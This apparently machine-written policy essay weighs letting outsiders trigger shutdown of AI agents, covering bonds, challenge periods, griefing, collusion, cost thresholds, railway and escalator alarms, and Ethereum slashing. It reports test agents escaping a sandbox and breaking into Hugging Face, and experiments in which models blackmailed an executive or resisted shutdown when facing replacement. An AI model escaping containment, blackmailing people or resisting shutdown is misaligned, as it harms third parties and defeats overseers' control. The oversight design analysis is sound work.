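# Third-party triggered shutdown for AI agents: bonds, ratification, appeal, and protection against griefing and collusion

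## What it means to let outsiders stop an AI agent

Third-party triggered shutdown lets someone who neither owns nor runs an AI agent have it stopped after seeing it do wrong. In its full form, the outsider risks money to make the accusation, the agent immediately halts or loses some of its powers, and someone else later decides whether the stop was right. No working scheme of exactly this kind appears to exist for AI agents. Most of the evidence about how one would work comes from blockchains, where strangers can already earn money by accusing one another, and from older public rights such as the right to pull the passenger alarm on a train.

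In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models when agents built on them escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Hugging Face's staff noticed the intrusion, closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but they could not tell who was attacking them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system and leaves open whether the underlying model was commercial or one that anyone can download.

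OpenAI has since dated the break-in to 11–13 July. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was safe. Two days later an alert went off inside its research systems, and on 20 July its staff connected that alert with the attack in the news, told Hugging Face and stopped the tests. In the week between the break-in and that warning, Hugging Face could defend its own machines but could do nothing about the source of the attack. On 19 July agents in OpenAI's test environment were still widening their access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Earlier, on 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced an alert to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.

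Hugging Face could not have used a right to stop those agents without a way to find out where to send the demand. It may already have had the clues it needed. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. A body able to match such traces to a company might have shortened the week, though nobody can say by how much.

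### Who can stop an agent today

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, taking actions with little human supervision. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls an agent an "autopilot" and a language model, which produces content on request, a "copilot". A language model can draft a shopping list, but an agent can also choose the supplier, place the order and pay. An agent is usually a language model joined to a program that calls the model repeatedly and passes its output to tools such as a browser, a company database or a payment account.

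Several parties can halt an AI agent. The model's developer can refuse to answer the agent's requests. The operator, the person or firm that runs the agent and profits from it, can shut it down or withdraw its access to tools. The cloud host can switch off the servers. *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from a Georgetown University research center, calls whoever has technical control an "intervention owner" and points out that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. These interventions differ a good deal in how much they stop.

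All of these people are insiders, and so are the intended users of the better shutdown tools that companies are now building. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt anything from a single request to a whole company account. It also describes OpenAI's rule, adopted after the Hugging Face incident, that when an automated monitor flags dangerous behavior, responders must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That rule puts the burden on whoever wants the agent to keep running, as a stop by outsiders would, but OpenAI still controls the alarm, the responders and the decision.

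Governments can sometimes stop an AI system from outside, using whatever existing law is available. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone until the end of the month. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law halts dangerous systems, notes that the order was an export-control measure, that officials disclosed no specific security finding, and that Anthropic disputed the grounds. There was no settled way to contest the order.

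A right for outsiders to stop an AI agent would give that power to parties whose information and interests differ from the operator's. Outsiders often notice harm first because it affects them directly, and they do not lose revenue when the agent halts. However, they know less than the operator about what the agent was supposed to do, and some would be glad to see it fail. A witness is a human or machine that uses this right, and the trigger is the witness's formal act that starts the stop.

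### How often harmful systems go unstopped

Perez has made the most direct attempt to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The study used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of 1,480 reported harms and near harms going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of the incidents to develop coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently apply the rules to the other 1,400. The models labeled each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and, if nothing did, whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements between the models by a procedure fixed in advance and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

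Of the 1,213 that remained, 972 (80 percent) involved no stop. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, agencies or executives ordered a halt 58 times, courts ordered one 41 times, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off 34 times. An automatic cut-off inside the system, which is what most people picture when they hear "kill switch", stopped it 32 times.

The headline figure of 80 percent describes reported incidents, not AI systems at large. A catalog of things that went wrong will contain few stops that worked, since a harm that somebody quietly averted seldom makes the news. The coding rules also did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, and when Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, five needed correcting. The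 headline figure would probably still be large after accounting for these problems, but it doesn't show how many of the 972 an outsider would have seen in time.

Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 incidents somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but nobody had one available, because legal authority was missing in 506 and the technology was missing in 126. A new legal right therefore looks like a suitable remedy for most of those 632. It looks less useful for agents, where the technology was missing in 30 such incidents and legal authority in only 5, because a right to demand a stop is worth little when nobody can halt the machine. However, these agent numbers are small and mostly cover vehicles and robots. Only six of the 30 incidents involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about programs that buy, sell and send messages.

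Perez also reviewed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI to see which require that someone be able to stop a system. Seven contain a binding requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system while it runs. The other four cover stopping a service or its use. Even in the EU, the power to stop a running system belongs to the firm that uses it and the overseer that firm appoints. A member of the public may complain to a market surveillance authority, which only has to take the complaint into account.

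Perez complains that this body of law leaves out bystanders. Older safety rules include them, for example by letting anyone near an escalator press the red stop button. But one of Perez's own examples suggests that people may not use a stopping right even when it is free and a life depends on it. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without touching the marked button, and he died ten days later. This is one reason to consider paying witnesses.

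The law has one recent example of an outsider's demand that works quickly. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a person who appears in an intimate image published without consent can require a US platform to remove it within 48 hours, without a court order. But the demand applies to a single picture, and removing the wrong picture rarely shuts a business for a day.

### The proposals of 2026

Lawmakers have since proposed several kill switches. The most detailed text before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model from producing output, cut off users or shut the system down. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and find that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include a loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown instruction,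 and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. The power would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology.

An order would take effect at once. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Outsiders could write to the department, but the bill would not require it to answer, and they could not trigger an order or appeal a decision not to act. The bill also excludes incidents within "structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion covered the Hugging Face break-in because it began in a test, and the department could have replied that the damage happened outside one.

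Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. It has not become law. On 12 November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it as a proposal, along with Senate bill 5417 and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. They write that such proposals would require companies to have a switch, and that some would let government officials order its use. They mention no power for outsiders, but they cover several texts in a short summary, so the Senate bill or the California order could still include a complaints procedure.

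Congress shows no sign of passing an AI kill switch bill quickly. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in mid-September that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on any of its main AI bills. Kennedy, a Republican, then tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and the Senate blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse.

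### Two ways to abuse the right

One reason to keep the power with officials is that if anyone can stop an agent, people with bad motives can too. Suppose an agent buys stock for a chain of shops. Stopping it costs its operator $2,000 an hour, and reviewing a stop takes 24 hours. If the agent commits a real violation, such as placing orders on the accounts of firms that never authorized it, outsiders lose $50,000 an hour for 20 hours, or $1 million in all.

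A competitor wants the same scarce goods as the agent, so on the morning they go on sale, the competitor files a trigger against the agent, knowing that it has done nothing wrong. This is a false trigger, a term that also covers honest mistakes. The agent is idle for a day, and its operator loses $48,000. Griefing means using a procedure to hurt someone else, even at a loss to oneself. It is usually measured by the griefing factor, which is the victim's loss divided by the attacker's. If the competitor forfeits $4,800 for its false accusation, the factor is 10, not counting anything the competitor makes on the goods.

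Collusion needs at least two people. Suppose three judges decide by majority vote whether a stop was justified, and a successful witness receives $30,000 from the operator's deposit. A witness files a false trigger and promises two of the judges $10,000 each. They confirm it, the witness gets their own deposit back, and the three divide the reward. Requiring a larger deposit from the witness would not have deterred them, because they never expected to lose it. An operator can also collude with the judges by paying them to reject a true accusation so that a profitable violation continues.

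### The steps of a stop

The first step in stopping an agent is to collect evidence. A supplier that sees the example agent ordering on another firm's account gathers order records, messages, the account holder's statement that it gave no permission, and anything else that might prove the violation. How much evidence the supplier must show, and who could have forged it, depend on the kind of violation.

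The supplier then deposits a bond along with the trigger and forfeits the money if the accusation fails. The bond is meant to deter people like the competitor, but it also discourages honest witnesses who are short of cash or unsure of their case. If they stay silent, the result can be a missed violation, meaning a real violation that nobody stops in time.

Next the trigger takes effect, before anyone has judged it. In the example, review takes 24 hours and the violation is over in 20, so a stop that waited for the verdict would come too late to prevent any of the damage. Acting before the verdict therefore makes sense, even though it looks unfair to the operator. The trigger might only remove the agent's power to spend, rather than halt it completely.

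A fixed challenge period follows, in which the operator and others may object before the accusation becomes final. For example, the operator might produce a contract that allowed the orders. A short period gets an innocent agent running sooner but gives people less time to notice a problem.

Then a ratifier, which may be a person, a body or a program, confirms or rejects the stop. If the ratifier confirms it, the witness recovers the bond and may collect a reward, and the agent stays off or goes back to its operator for repair. If the ratifier rejects it, the witness loses the bond and the agent resumes. The losing side can appeal to someone else, and an operator whose agent was stopped needlessly can use the appeal to ask for its $48,000. Every stage from the bond onward has a close or loose counterpart in systems that already handle large sums.

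### What blockchains offer for comparison

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers share without a central owner, so they need a way to agree on which transactions count. Under proof of stake, participants called validators deposit money, their stake, for the right to propose and confirm new blocks of transactions. Ethereum, the largest proof-of-stake blockchain, has worked this way since September 2022. Its software picks a validator at random to propose each block, and others vote on it. Validators earn income for doing this properly. A validator's influence depends on the size of its stake, so an attacker gains nothing by creating false identities without the money to back them.

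Slashing penalizes a validator for cheating by taking some or all of its stake. On Ethereum, the main offenses are signing contradictory messages, such as two different blocks for the same place in the ledger. Validators sign what they send, so anyone who finds both messages has complete proof. The software checks the signatures, takes part of the stake, and removes the validator. The finder doesn't need to post a bond, because a bogus proof fails the check and the accused loses nothing.

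An optimistic rollup is a cheaper system that runs alongside a main blockchain. It processes transactions itself and periodically posts the result to the main chain, which does not recompute it. It is called "optimistic" because the main chain accepts the result unless somebody objects within a challenge period, often about a week. The party that posts a result puts up a bond, and so does a challenger. In the common design, the two sides then narrow their disagreement, round by round, to a single step of the computation. The main chain carries out that step, and whoever was wrong loses money.

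These systems are useful comparisons because the accuser and the accused can be strangers. Neither has to trust the other or hold any office, because the systems rely on money instead of reputation. Cheats risk losing a stake, and accusers also risk losing a bond where an accusation could do damage. Designers have had years to watch people try to profit from the rules of these systems, but shutdown rights over AI agents have no such track record.

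The resemblance has some practical limits. A blockchain can seize a stake because the stake is on the ledger, but it cannot switch off a server, so someone who controls the machine must cooperate. The timing also differs, because nobody can rely on a rollup's result until the challenge period ends, whereas a trigger against an agent does damage from the first hour, whether or not the claim behind it turns out to be true.

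The deepest difference is in what counts as a violation. Two conflicting signatures are an offense whatever the validator meant by them, and a computation has one right answer. But if the example agent buys every available unit of a scarce component in an hour, that might be good purchasing, a breach of its instructions or an unlawful attempt to corner a market, depending on contracts, intentions and local law. No program can settle this by checking a signature, so it has to be decided by a person, who can make mistakes or take a bribe.

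## Weighing a false stop against a missed violation

A witness who accuses an agent can be wrong, and so can the person who judges the accusation. Any right to stop agents will therefore leave some innocent agents idle and some guilty ones running. How sure anyone should be before stopping an agent depends on how much harm each mistake does.

Suppose a false stop costs F, a missed violation costs M, and p is the probability, given the evidence so far, that the agent is committing a violation. Stopping the agent is a mistake only if it has done nothing wrong, so the average loss from stopping is (1 − p) × F. Letting it run is a mistake only if the violation is real, so the average loss from waiting is p × M. Stopping is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which works out as

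p > F / (F + M)

The threshold for stopping an agent is a 50 percent chance of a violation if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 10 percent if a missed violation is nine times as harmful as a false stop.

Engineers and judges have used this rule for decades. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on when an AI system should act and when it should refer a task to someone else, traces it to Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on when an automatic classifier should decline to answer. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), Posner applied it to preliminary injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something before a trial decides the case. A distributor had won an injunction against a supplier that had dropped it. Under Posner's formula, a court grants an injunction if the harm of wrongly refusing it, multiplied by the chance that refusing is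 wrong, is greater than the harm of wrongly granting it, multiplied by the chance that granting is wrong.

A trigger is like a preliminary injunction because it takes effect before the verdict. However, Posner's formula counts only irreparable harm, which is harm that a later judgment cannot remedy. An operator certain to recover its losses from a false stop would have almost no irreparable harm, so the threshold would fall close to zero. That would be too low for a shutdown scheme, because compensation only moves the loss to whoever pays it.

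### Thresholds for the example agent

A false 24-hour stop costs the example agent's operator $48,000, and a missed violation costs outsiders $1 million. The threshold probability of a violation is therefore 48,000 / 1,048,000, or 4.6 percent. The agent should stop even if the odds are twenty to one against a violation, because a day's lost business costs far less than a violation would.

A milder response needs less evidence. A one-hour pause costs the operator $2,000, so the threshold is 0.2 percent. Permanent termination, which might cost $3 million in lost business and rebuilding, has a threshold of 75 percent. A tip with a 1 percent chance of being right would justify pausing the agent for an hour, but not for a day or permanently.

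These figures hold only if the stop prevents the whole harm. A one-hour pause does that only if someone uses the hour to investigate. If nobody does, and the agent then resumes placing unauthorized orders, the pause might prevent one hour of damage, or $50,000, which raises the threshold to 3.8 percent. If the violation just finishes an hour later, the pause prevents nothing. The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on the rules for what happens when it expires.

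A late trigger also prevents less harm. If the witness acts halfway through the 20-hour violation, a stop can prevent only $500,000 of it, and the threshold for a 24-hour stop rises to 8.8 percent. At the start of the last hour, the threshold is 49 percent. So M should be the harm a stop would still prevent, not the total harm of the violation. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on AI assistants that offer help without being asked, makes a similar adjustment by multiplying the loss from staying silent by the chance that the user needs help.

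The value of a stop also depends on what happens afterward. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) considers alarms that restart an AI agent when it appears to be failing. In its worked example, an alarm of fixed accuracy lowers the agent's success rate by five percentage points if restarts never succeed, has no effect if they succeed 10 percent of the time, and raises the rate by 35 points if they succeed 80 percent of the time. Likewise, a witness's accusation is worth more if somebody can repair the agent than if the agent will resume with the same fault.

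### When violations are rare

The rule requires a value for p, which people tend to overestimate when violations are rare. Suppose violations occur on ten of 10,000 agent-days (one agent running for one day), and a witness checks every agent-day. The witness catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly accuses 1 percent of the innocent agents. That produces nine true triggers and about 100 false ones, so only 8.3 percent of the triggers are correct.

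Stopping the agent every time saves money even though eleven of every twelve stops are mistakes, because the share of stops that are justified, 8.3 percent, is above the 4.6 percent threshold. The nine justified stops save $9 million, and the 100 false ones cost about $4.8 million.

The margin is thin, though, because the scheme breaks even when the witness wrongly accuses about 1.9 percent of innocent agents. If that rate were 2 percent instead of 1 percent, there would be about 200 false triggers, only 4.3 percent of all triggers would be right, and the scheme would lose money. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates a similar break-even rate for alarms that stop and reset AI-controlled robots. It divides the savings from ending failed attempts early by the extra cost of a false alarm, which includes the reset and the new attempt.

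Griefing can use up this margin too. If competitors filed 100 bad-faith triggers on top of the honest witness's 109, they would do as much damage as doubling the witness's error rate. The scheme would no longer be worth having, even though the honest witness was as accurate as before. If violations were ten times rarer, fewer than 1 percent of the witness's triggers would be correct, and only the one-hour pause would make sense among the three responses.

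More evidence can justify acting on a weak trigger. Suppose the owner of an account that the agent used says it never gave permission, and such a statement is ten times as likely when the violation is real as when it is not. The chance that the trigger is right then rises from 8.3 to about 47 percent, which is more than enough for a 24-hour stop but not enough for termination.

The 90 percent catch rate is an assumption, but Perez cites a 2026 study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected 94.7 percent of violations by agents that drifted off course, on average 3.7 steps in advance. A supplier that sees only the orders it receives would probably do worse than a monitor that can follow the agent step by step.

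### When stopping does damage

A stop can do harm even when the accusation is true, but so far we have counted only the harm of stopping an innocent agent. If the example agent halts halfway through a batch of orders, some suppliers may ship goods that nobody pays for, and some shops may get half of what they need. If D is this damage, which occurs whether or not the agent is guilty, the threshold becomes (F + D) / (F + M).

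If D is $50,000, the threshold rises from 4.6 to 9.4 percent, and the witness whose triggers are right 8.3 percent of the time no longer meets it. That witness breaks even at about $39,000 of damage per stop. If D reaches $1 million, stopping does at least as much harm as the violation, so it isn't justified even when the violation is certain.

Some machines are dangerous to stop. An escalator that halts abruptly can throw its riders, so Washington's transit authority used a slower "glide stop" when there was no emergency. In a chemical plant, a sudden shutdown can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent. According to Perez, California's rule for oil refineries deals with this risk by letting any employee recommend a shutdown but giving the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

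Perez also describes a 2013 disaster in Quebec that began with a sensible stop. An engineer had parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope overnight, with a locomotive running to supply the air brakes. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical power, as the railway's instructions directed, and had no reason to doubt that this was safe. The air pressure leaked away, and the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train. It rolled downhill and derailed in the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

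An outside witness would often know little about what depends on an AI agent. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and someone has to close each of them. If only the operator knows what they are, outsiders will tend to underestimate D.

A false stop can also cause losses that continue after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous to the one that had failed, but the government issued a similar one. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. For the example agent, $48,000 covers a day's lost business, but it would be too low if customers switched permanently to a competitor.

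### Escalators and the people who walk past

In a fatal escalator accident in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, about 12 people walked past the trapped man, and roughly 18 minutes passed before anyone called 911, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Perez reports that two riders pulled at him briefly, then moved on.

Other riders have done better. On 31 July, a woman's clothing caught in the same escalator, and a fellow rider pressed the stop button, for which the transit authority praised them (Elevator World, 2026). WHDH (2026), a Boston television station, reported that this rider was just ahead of her. The escalator stopped within about two minutes, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. In June, passers-by stopped another escalator in neighboring Cambridge, and the trapped person was unhurt (City of Cambridge,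 *Escalator Safety*, 2026). CBS News reported that in 2021 an escalator malfunctioned at Boston's Back Bay station, and riders fell on top of one another until one of them found the button.

These few news stories cannot establish how often people use a stop button, but they suggest that the February accident was not typical and that publicity may help. The transit authority ran a campaign after the man's death to remind riders about the buttons, and video of the accident had been in the news in May, so the later rescuers may have known what to do.

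Training and a duty to act don't guarantee that people will use a stop either. When an aircraft's approach to the runway is unstable, pilots are supposed to break off the landing and go around. Perez cites a 2017 report for the Flight Safety Foundation by Blajev and Curtis, which found that pilots go around in only about 3 percent of these cases.

Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. The fear of pranks had some basis. In Los Angeles, a maintenance worker told the transit agency's newsletter, Metro (2008), that security cameras had shown children shutting down every escalator in a station, which his team then had to spend time and money restarting. Yet the same article reported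 that the escalators ran 99 percent of the time. Unless pranks often injure people, a button that might save a life is worth a few minutes of walking upstairs, and the authority was wrong to hide it.

### From passenger brake to passenger alarm

British railways have better data because they record delays by the minute. In 2018, passengers on Greater Anglia trains in the east of England set off the emergency alarm without good reason 219 times. The local Gazette (2019) reported that this caused around 4,100 minutes of delays, or about 19 minutes each time. The company spoke of malicious acts, but its examples included people who had slept through their stop or just wanted to get off. Those passengers were selfish, but they weren't griefing, because they didn't want to hurt anyone.

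The total is also small for a railway. The Office of Rail and Road's *TOC Key Statistics (April 2021 to March 2022)* (2022) records about 789,000 minutes of delay involving Greater Anglia in the year to March 2019, so misused alarms accounted for roughly half of one percent. The BBC's *Train emergency alarm delays rise as more passengers call for help* reports that passengers across Britain activated alarms of all kinds more than 8,500 times in the year to August 2019, for good reasons and bad, and caused over 174,000 minutes of delay. It gives the number of rail journeys as 1.8 billion a year, which works out to about one activation for every 200,000 journeys. Passengers pay nothing to use the alarm unless they are fined for misusing it.

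It is harder to say how many of these activations were false. Rayo's *Passengers 'pulling the cord' delay trains* lists examples from another company, South Western Railway, including a passenger who had dropped a phone out of the window and another who was worried about an unattended bag. The second passenger caused a 17-minute delay but may well have been acting responsibly. The BBC also interviewed Sam Jennings, a wheelchair user whom staff often failed to meet with a ramp. She considered it an emergency if she could not get off at her stop, and the train company agreed that she would have been justified in using the alarm. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that 13 percent of activations on Greater Anglia over five months in 2021 came from customers who wanted help.

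Perez found that the 1933 railway rule book required a notice on the alarm handle threatening a £5 penalty for improper use, and the fine today can reach £1,000. People still misuse the alarm, but nobody knows how much more often they would without the fine. Railways can collect a fine only if they catch the culprit, which is one argument for taking a bond in advance.

The larger change was in what the alarm does. An 1868 law required only that passengers have a way to communicate with the crew. By 1933 the handle was labelled as a way to stop the train. On current trains, an alarm still applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations the driver usually decides whether to stop immediately or continue to somewhere safer. Stopping in a tunnel can trap passengers with a fire, and stopping in open country can delay an ambulance. Greater Anglia tells passengers who feel ill to wait for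 the next station.

Leaving the decision to the driver also has risks. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. In 2023, at Clapham Common, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves off a train that was partly in a tunnel. The alarm worked in both cases, but the passengers could not tell that anyone had noticed.

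Under the current standard for mainline trains, published by the standards body BSI, a train stops automatically if the driver fails to acknowledge the alarm. OpenAI's 30-minute rule similarly pauses the activity by default. In *Preventing unsolicited brake applications*, a project due to finish in 2027, RSSB is still looking for a new alarm design that protects passengers without causing unnecessary delays.

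The railway's solution would work poorly for AI agents if the operator took the driver's place. A driver is on the train, shares the danger and gains little by ignoring a real emergency, whereas an agent's operator may be far from the harm and may profit while the agent keeps running. Somebody has to judge the outsider's alarm, but it should be someone who does not benefit from finding it false.

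### Who pays for each mistake

The threshold formula adds up losses as if one party bore them all. In practice, the operator bears most of the cost of a false stop, and outsiders bear most of the cost of a missed violation. Suppose the example agent's operator expects to pay only 5 percent of the outsiders' losses, perhaps because few of them will sue. A missed violation then costs the operator $50,000 instead of $1 million, and the operator will not stop the agent until it is 49 percent sure of a violation. If the operator expects to pay nothing, it has no financial reason to stop the agent.

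A witness has the opposite incentive. A supplier that would lose $100,000 from a violation and pay nothing for a false stop gains by filing a trigger on the slightest suspicion. The witness's bond is meant to make it take some account of the operator's losses. Neither side is likely to consider the operator's customers, such as shops that run out of stock, though a false stop hurts them too.

Organizations tend to measure the losses they bear themselves. The railway companies know how many minutes of delay each alarm caused, but their published figures don't include the injuries that alarms prevented. An operator could likewise calculate precisely how much revenue it lost to false stops, while nobody would have a record of the damage that correct stops prevented. Anyone who judged a shutdown scheme by the available numbers would probably underrate it.

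For AI agents, even estimates of the harm from a false stop are mostly guesswork. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) studies monitors that look for trouble in the internal activity of an agent's language model. It limits how often they may raise a false alarm because false alarms lead to mistaken reviews and blocks, but it does not measure the harm these cause.

Nobody knows how often agents commit violations either. In one set of experiments that Perez reviews, leading models in a simulated company blackmailed an executive in 79 to 96 percent of runs after learning that they faced replacement. In a different test with realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16 percent of the time. Perez stresses that such experiments show what models can do and that no real-world rates exist. We therefore can't use these results to estimate how many of 10,000 ordinary agent-days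 would include a violation.

One way to handle this uncertainty is to try a range of costs. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for a system that helps decide whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order. It uses seven ratios between the costs of the two possible mistakes, and the resulting thresholds run from 10 to 91 percent. The same exercise for the example agent, with the harm from a missed violation ten times smaller or larger than $1 million, gives these thresholds:

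| Response | Violation costs $100,000 | Violation costs $1 million | Violation costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour pause | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 24-hour stop | 32% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Permanent termination | 97% | 75% | 23% |

A trigger from the witness whose triggers are right 8.3 percent of the time could justify a 24-hour stop in two of the three cases, and a one-hour pause in all three as long as someone uses the hour to investigate. It could never justify termination. *Removable Defects* argues that a system is badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes change. A shutdown scheme would likewise need an adjustable standard of proof, because a fixed one would be too strict for some agents and too loose for others.

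## What a witness must prove, and what slashing shows about proof

Whether to stop an agent depends on how likely it is that the agent is committing a violation, and the witness has to supply the evidence, such as a signed order, a server log or a copy of a message. Even an honest and careful witness can prove only some violations conclusively, and can only argue that the others occurred.

### Three kinds of violation

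A program can check some violations from the evidence alone. Suppose the example agent signs a promise to one supplier that it will buy a certain component only from that supplier in March, then signs the same promise to a rival. Anyone who holds both messages can run a program that checks the signatures and compares the component and the month. The result doesn't depend on the witness's honesty, and it will be the same a year later.

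Other violations are obvious to anyone watching at the time, but no program can confirm them afterward. If the agent checks a shop's website for new stock thousands of times a second, other customers cannot load the page, and any of them could report it. The shop's server log is weaker evidence, because the shop could have faked it.

The remaining violations need judgment. Suppose a sales agent tells a customer that only two units are left. There are two in the warehouse, but forty more will arrive tomorrow. The customer and the seller can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the message was deceptive, so a ratifier has to decide.

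In its white paper on the EIGEN token, Eigen Labs, a company that builds staking systems on Ethereum, separates violations that a program can check from those that observers can confirm. It calls the latter "intersubjectively attributable", meaning that "any two reasonable, observant humans" would agree on them. If a price service reports that a bitcoin is worth one dollar, anyone can look up the real price years later. But only people watching at the time can tell that someone withheld data that should have been public or flooded a website.

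This scheme does not cover matters of judgment, but Eigen Labs adds faults that only the victim can detect. For example, several computers that each store a piece of a secret might secretly pool the pieces to read it. The secret's owner may find out, but nobody else can tell whether the owner is lying. An AI agent that leaked a customer's price list would present the same problem, since the customer could have leaked it. Eigen Labs concludes that designers cannot punish such faults and can only make them harder to commit. A shutdown scheme can act on weaker evidence, because a modest probability of a violation is enough to justify a short pause.

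Clear rules can make a violation easier to prove. Eigen Labs points out that people agree more readily on whether someone broke a rule if they settled its terms beforehand. If a website publishes a limit of 60 requests a minute, observers only have to count requests, not decide what amounts to a flood. Several independent services that load the page every minute would provide better evidence than the website's own log. But a fixed limit also catches harmless agents that briefly exceed it and misses harmful ones that stay just below it.

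### How Ethereum proves an offense

Ethereum's slashing rules cover only violations that a program can check. Besides proposing blocks, validators vote about every six and a half minutes on the history of the chain. Each vote links two checkpoints: a source, which the validator already accepts, and a later target. According to eth2book.info's *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's guide to Ethereum, a validator commits an offense if it does any of the following:

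- signs two different blocks for the same place in the chain
- signs two different votes for the same target
- signs a vote that "surrounds" another of its votes, as a vote from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 5 surrounds one from 3 to 4

In each case the validator has contradicted itself, and it makes no difference whether anyone lost money.

Anyone running Ethereum's software can store the signed messages that pass through the network and search them for contradictions. If they find one, they send out both messages, and the next validator to propose a block can include them as a report. If the report is valid, slashing follows without a hearing.

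The validator that proposes the block gets the reward for a report, even if someone else found the offense. Ethereum's code includes a provision to give the finder seven-eighths of the reward, but the network doesn't use it because a proposer could copy the report and claim to be the finder. The system still works because it needs only one volunteer to search for offenses, and eth2book.info reports that there seem to be enough. Rated's *Slashings*, a public tally, credits Coinbase's validators with reporting 57 slashings, Kraken's with 38 and Binance's with 31. These large companies propose many blocks, so the figures don't show that they searched harder than anyone else.

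A witness against an AI agent could lose a reward in the same way if the evidence passed through someone able to copy it. One remedy is to register a fingerprint of the evidence first, which is a short code that a program computes from the file and that changes if anyone alters it. The witness could then reveal the evidence and prove they had it before anyone else.

The guilty validator's losses come in stages. It immediately pays an initial penalty and joins the queue to leave the network. Ethereum holds the rest of its stake for about 36 days and charges it as if it were offline. Eighteen days after the slashing, the validator pays a further penalty that depends on how much stake Ethereum has slashed in the 18 days on either side of its own offense:

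further penalty = the smaller of B and 3 × B × S / T

Here B is the validator's stake, S is the total stake of all validators slashed in those 36 days, and T is the total stake on Ethereum. The validator loses 3 percent of its stake if S is 1 percent of T, and all of it if S is a third of T. An attack on the chain's settled history would need about a third of all stake, so the penalty is largest when the slashed validators could together have done the most damage.

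The Pectra upgrade of May 2025 changed the penalties and let one validator hold up to 2,048 ETH, Ethereum's currency, so that large companies could merge many validators into one. Under the old rules, a validator that size would have immediately lost 64 ETH for a single mistake. In *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, mike and barnabé (2023) warned that this risk would discourage merging, and proposed an initial penalty that was fixed or grew more slowly than the stake. Ethereum kept the penalty proportional to the stake but made the fraction much smaller (*Electra -- The Beacon Chain*, Ethereum's official specification).

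| Rule | Before Pectra | Since Pectra |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stake that counts | 32 ETH | 2,048 ETH |
| Initial penalty | 1/32 of stake | 1/4,096 of stake |
| Initial penalty on 32 ETH | 1 ETH | 0.0078 ETH |
| Initial penalty on 2,048 ETH | Not possible | 0.5 ETH |
| Reward for a report | 1/512 of stake | 1/4,096 of stake |
| Further penalty | Up to the whole stake | Up to the whole stake |

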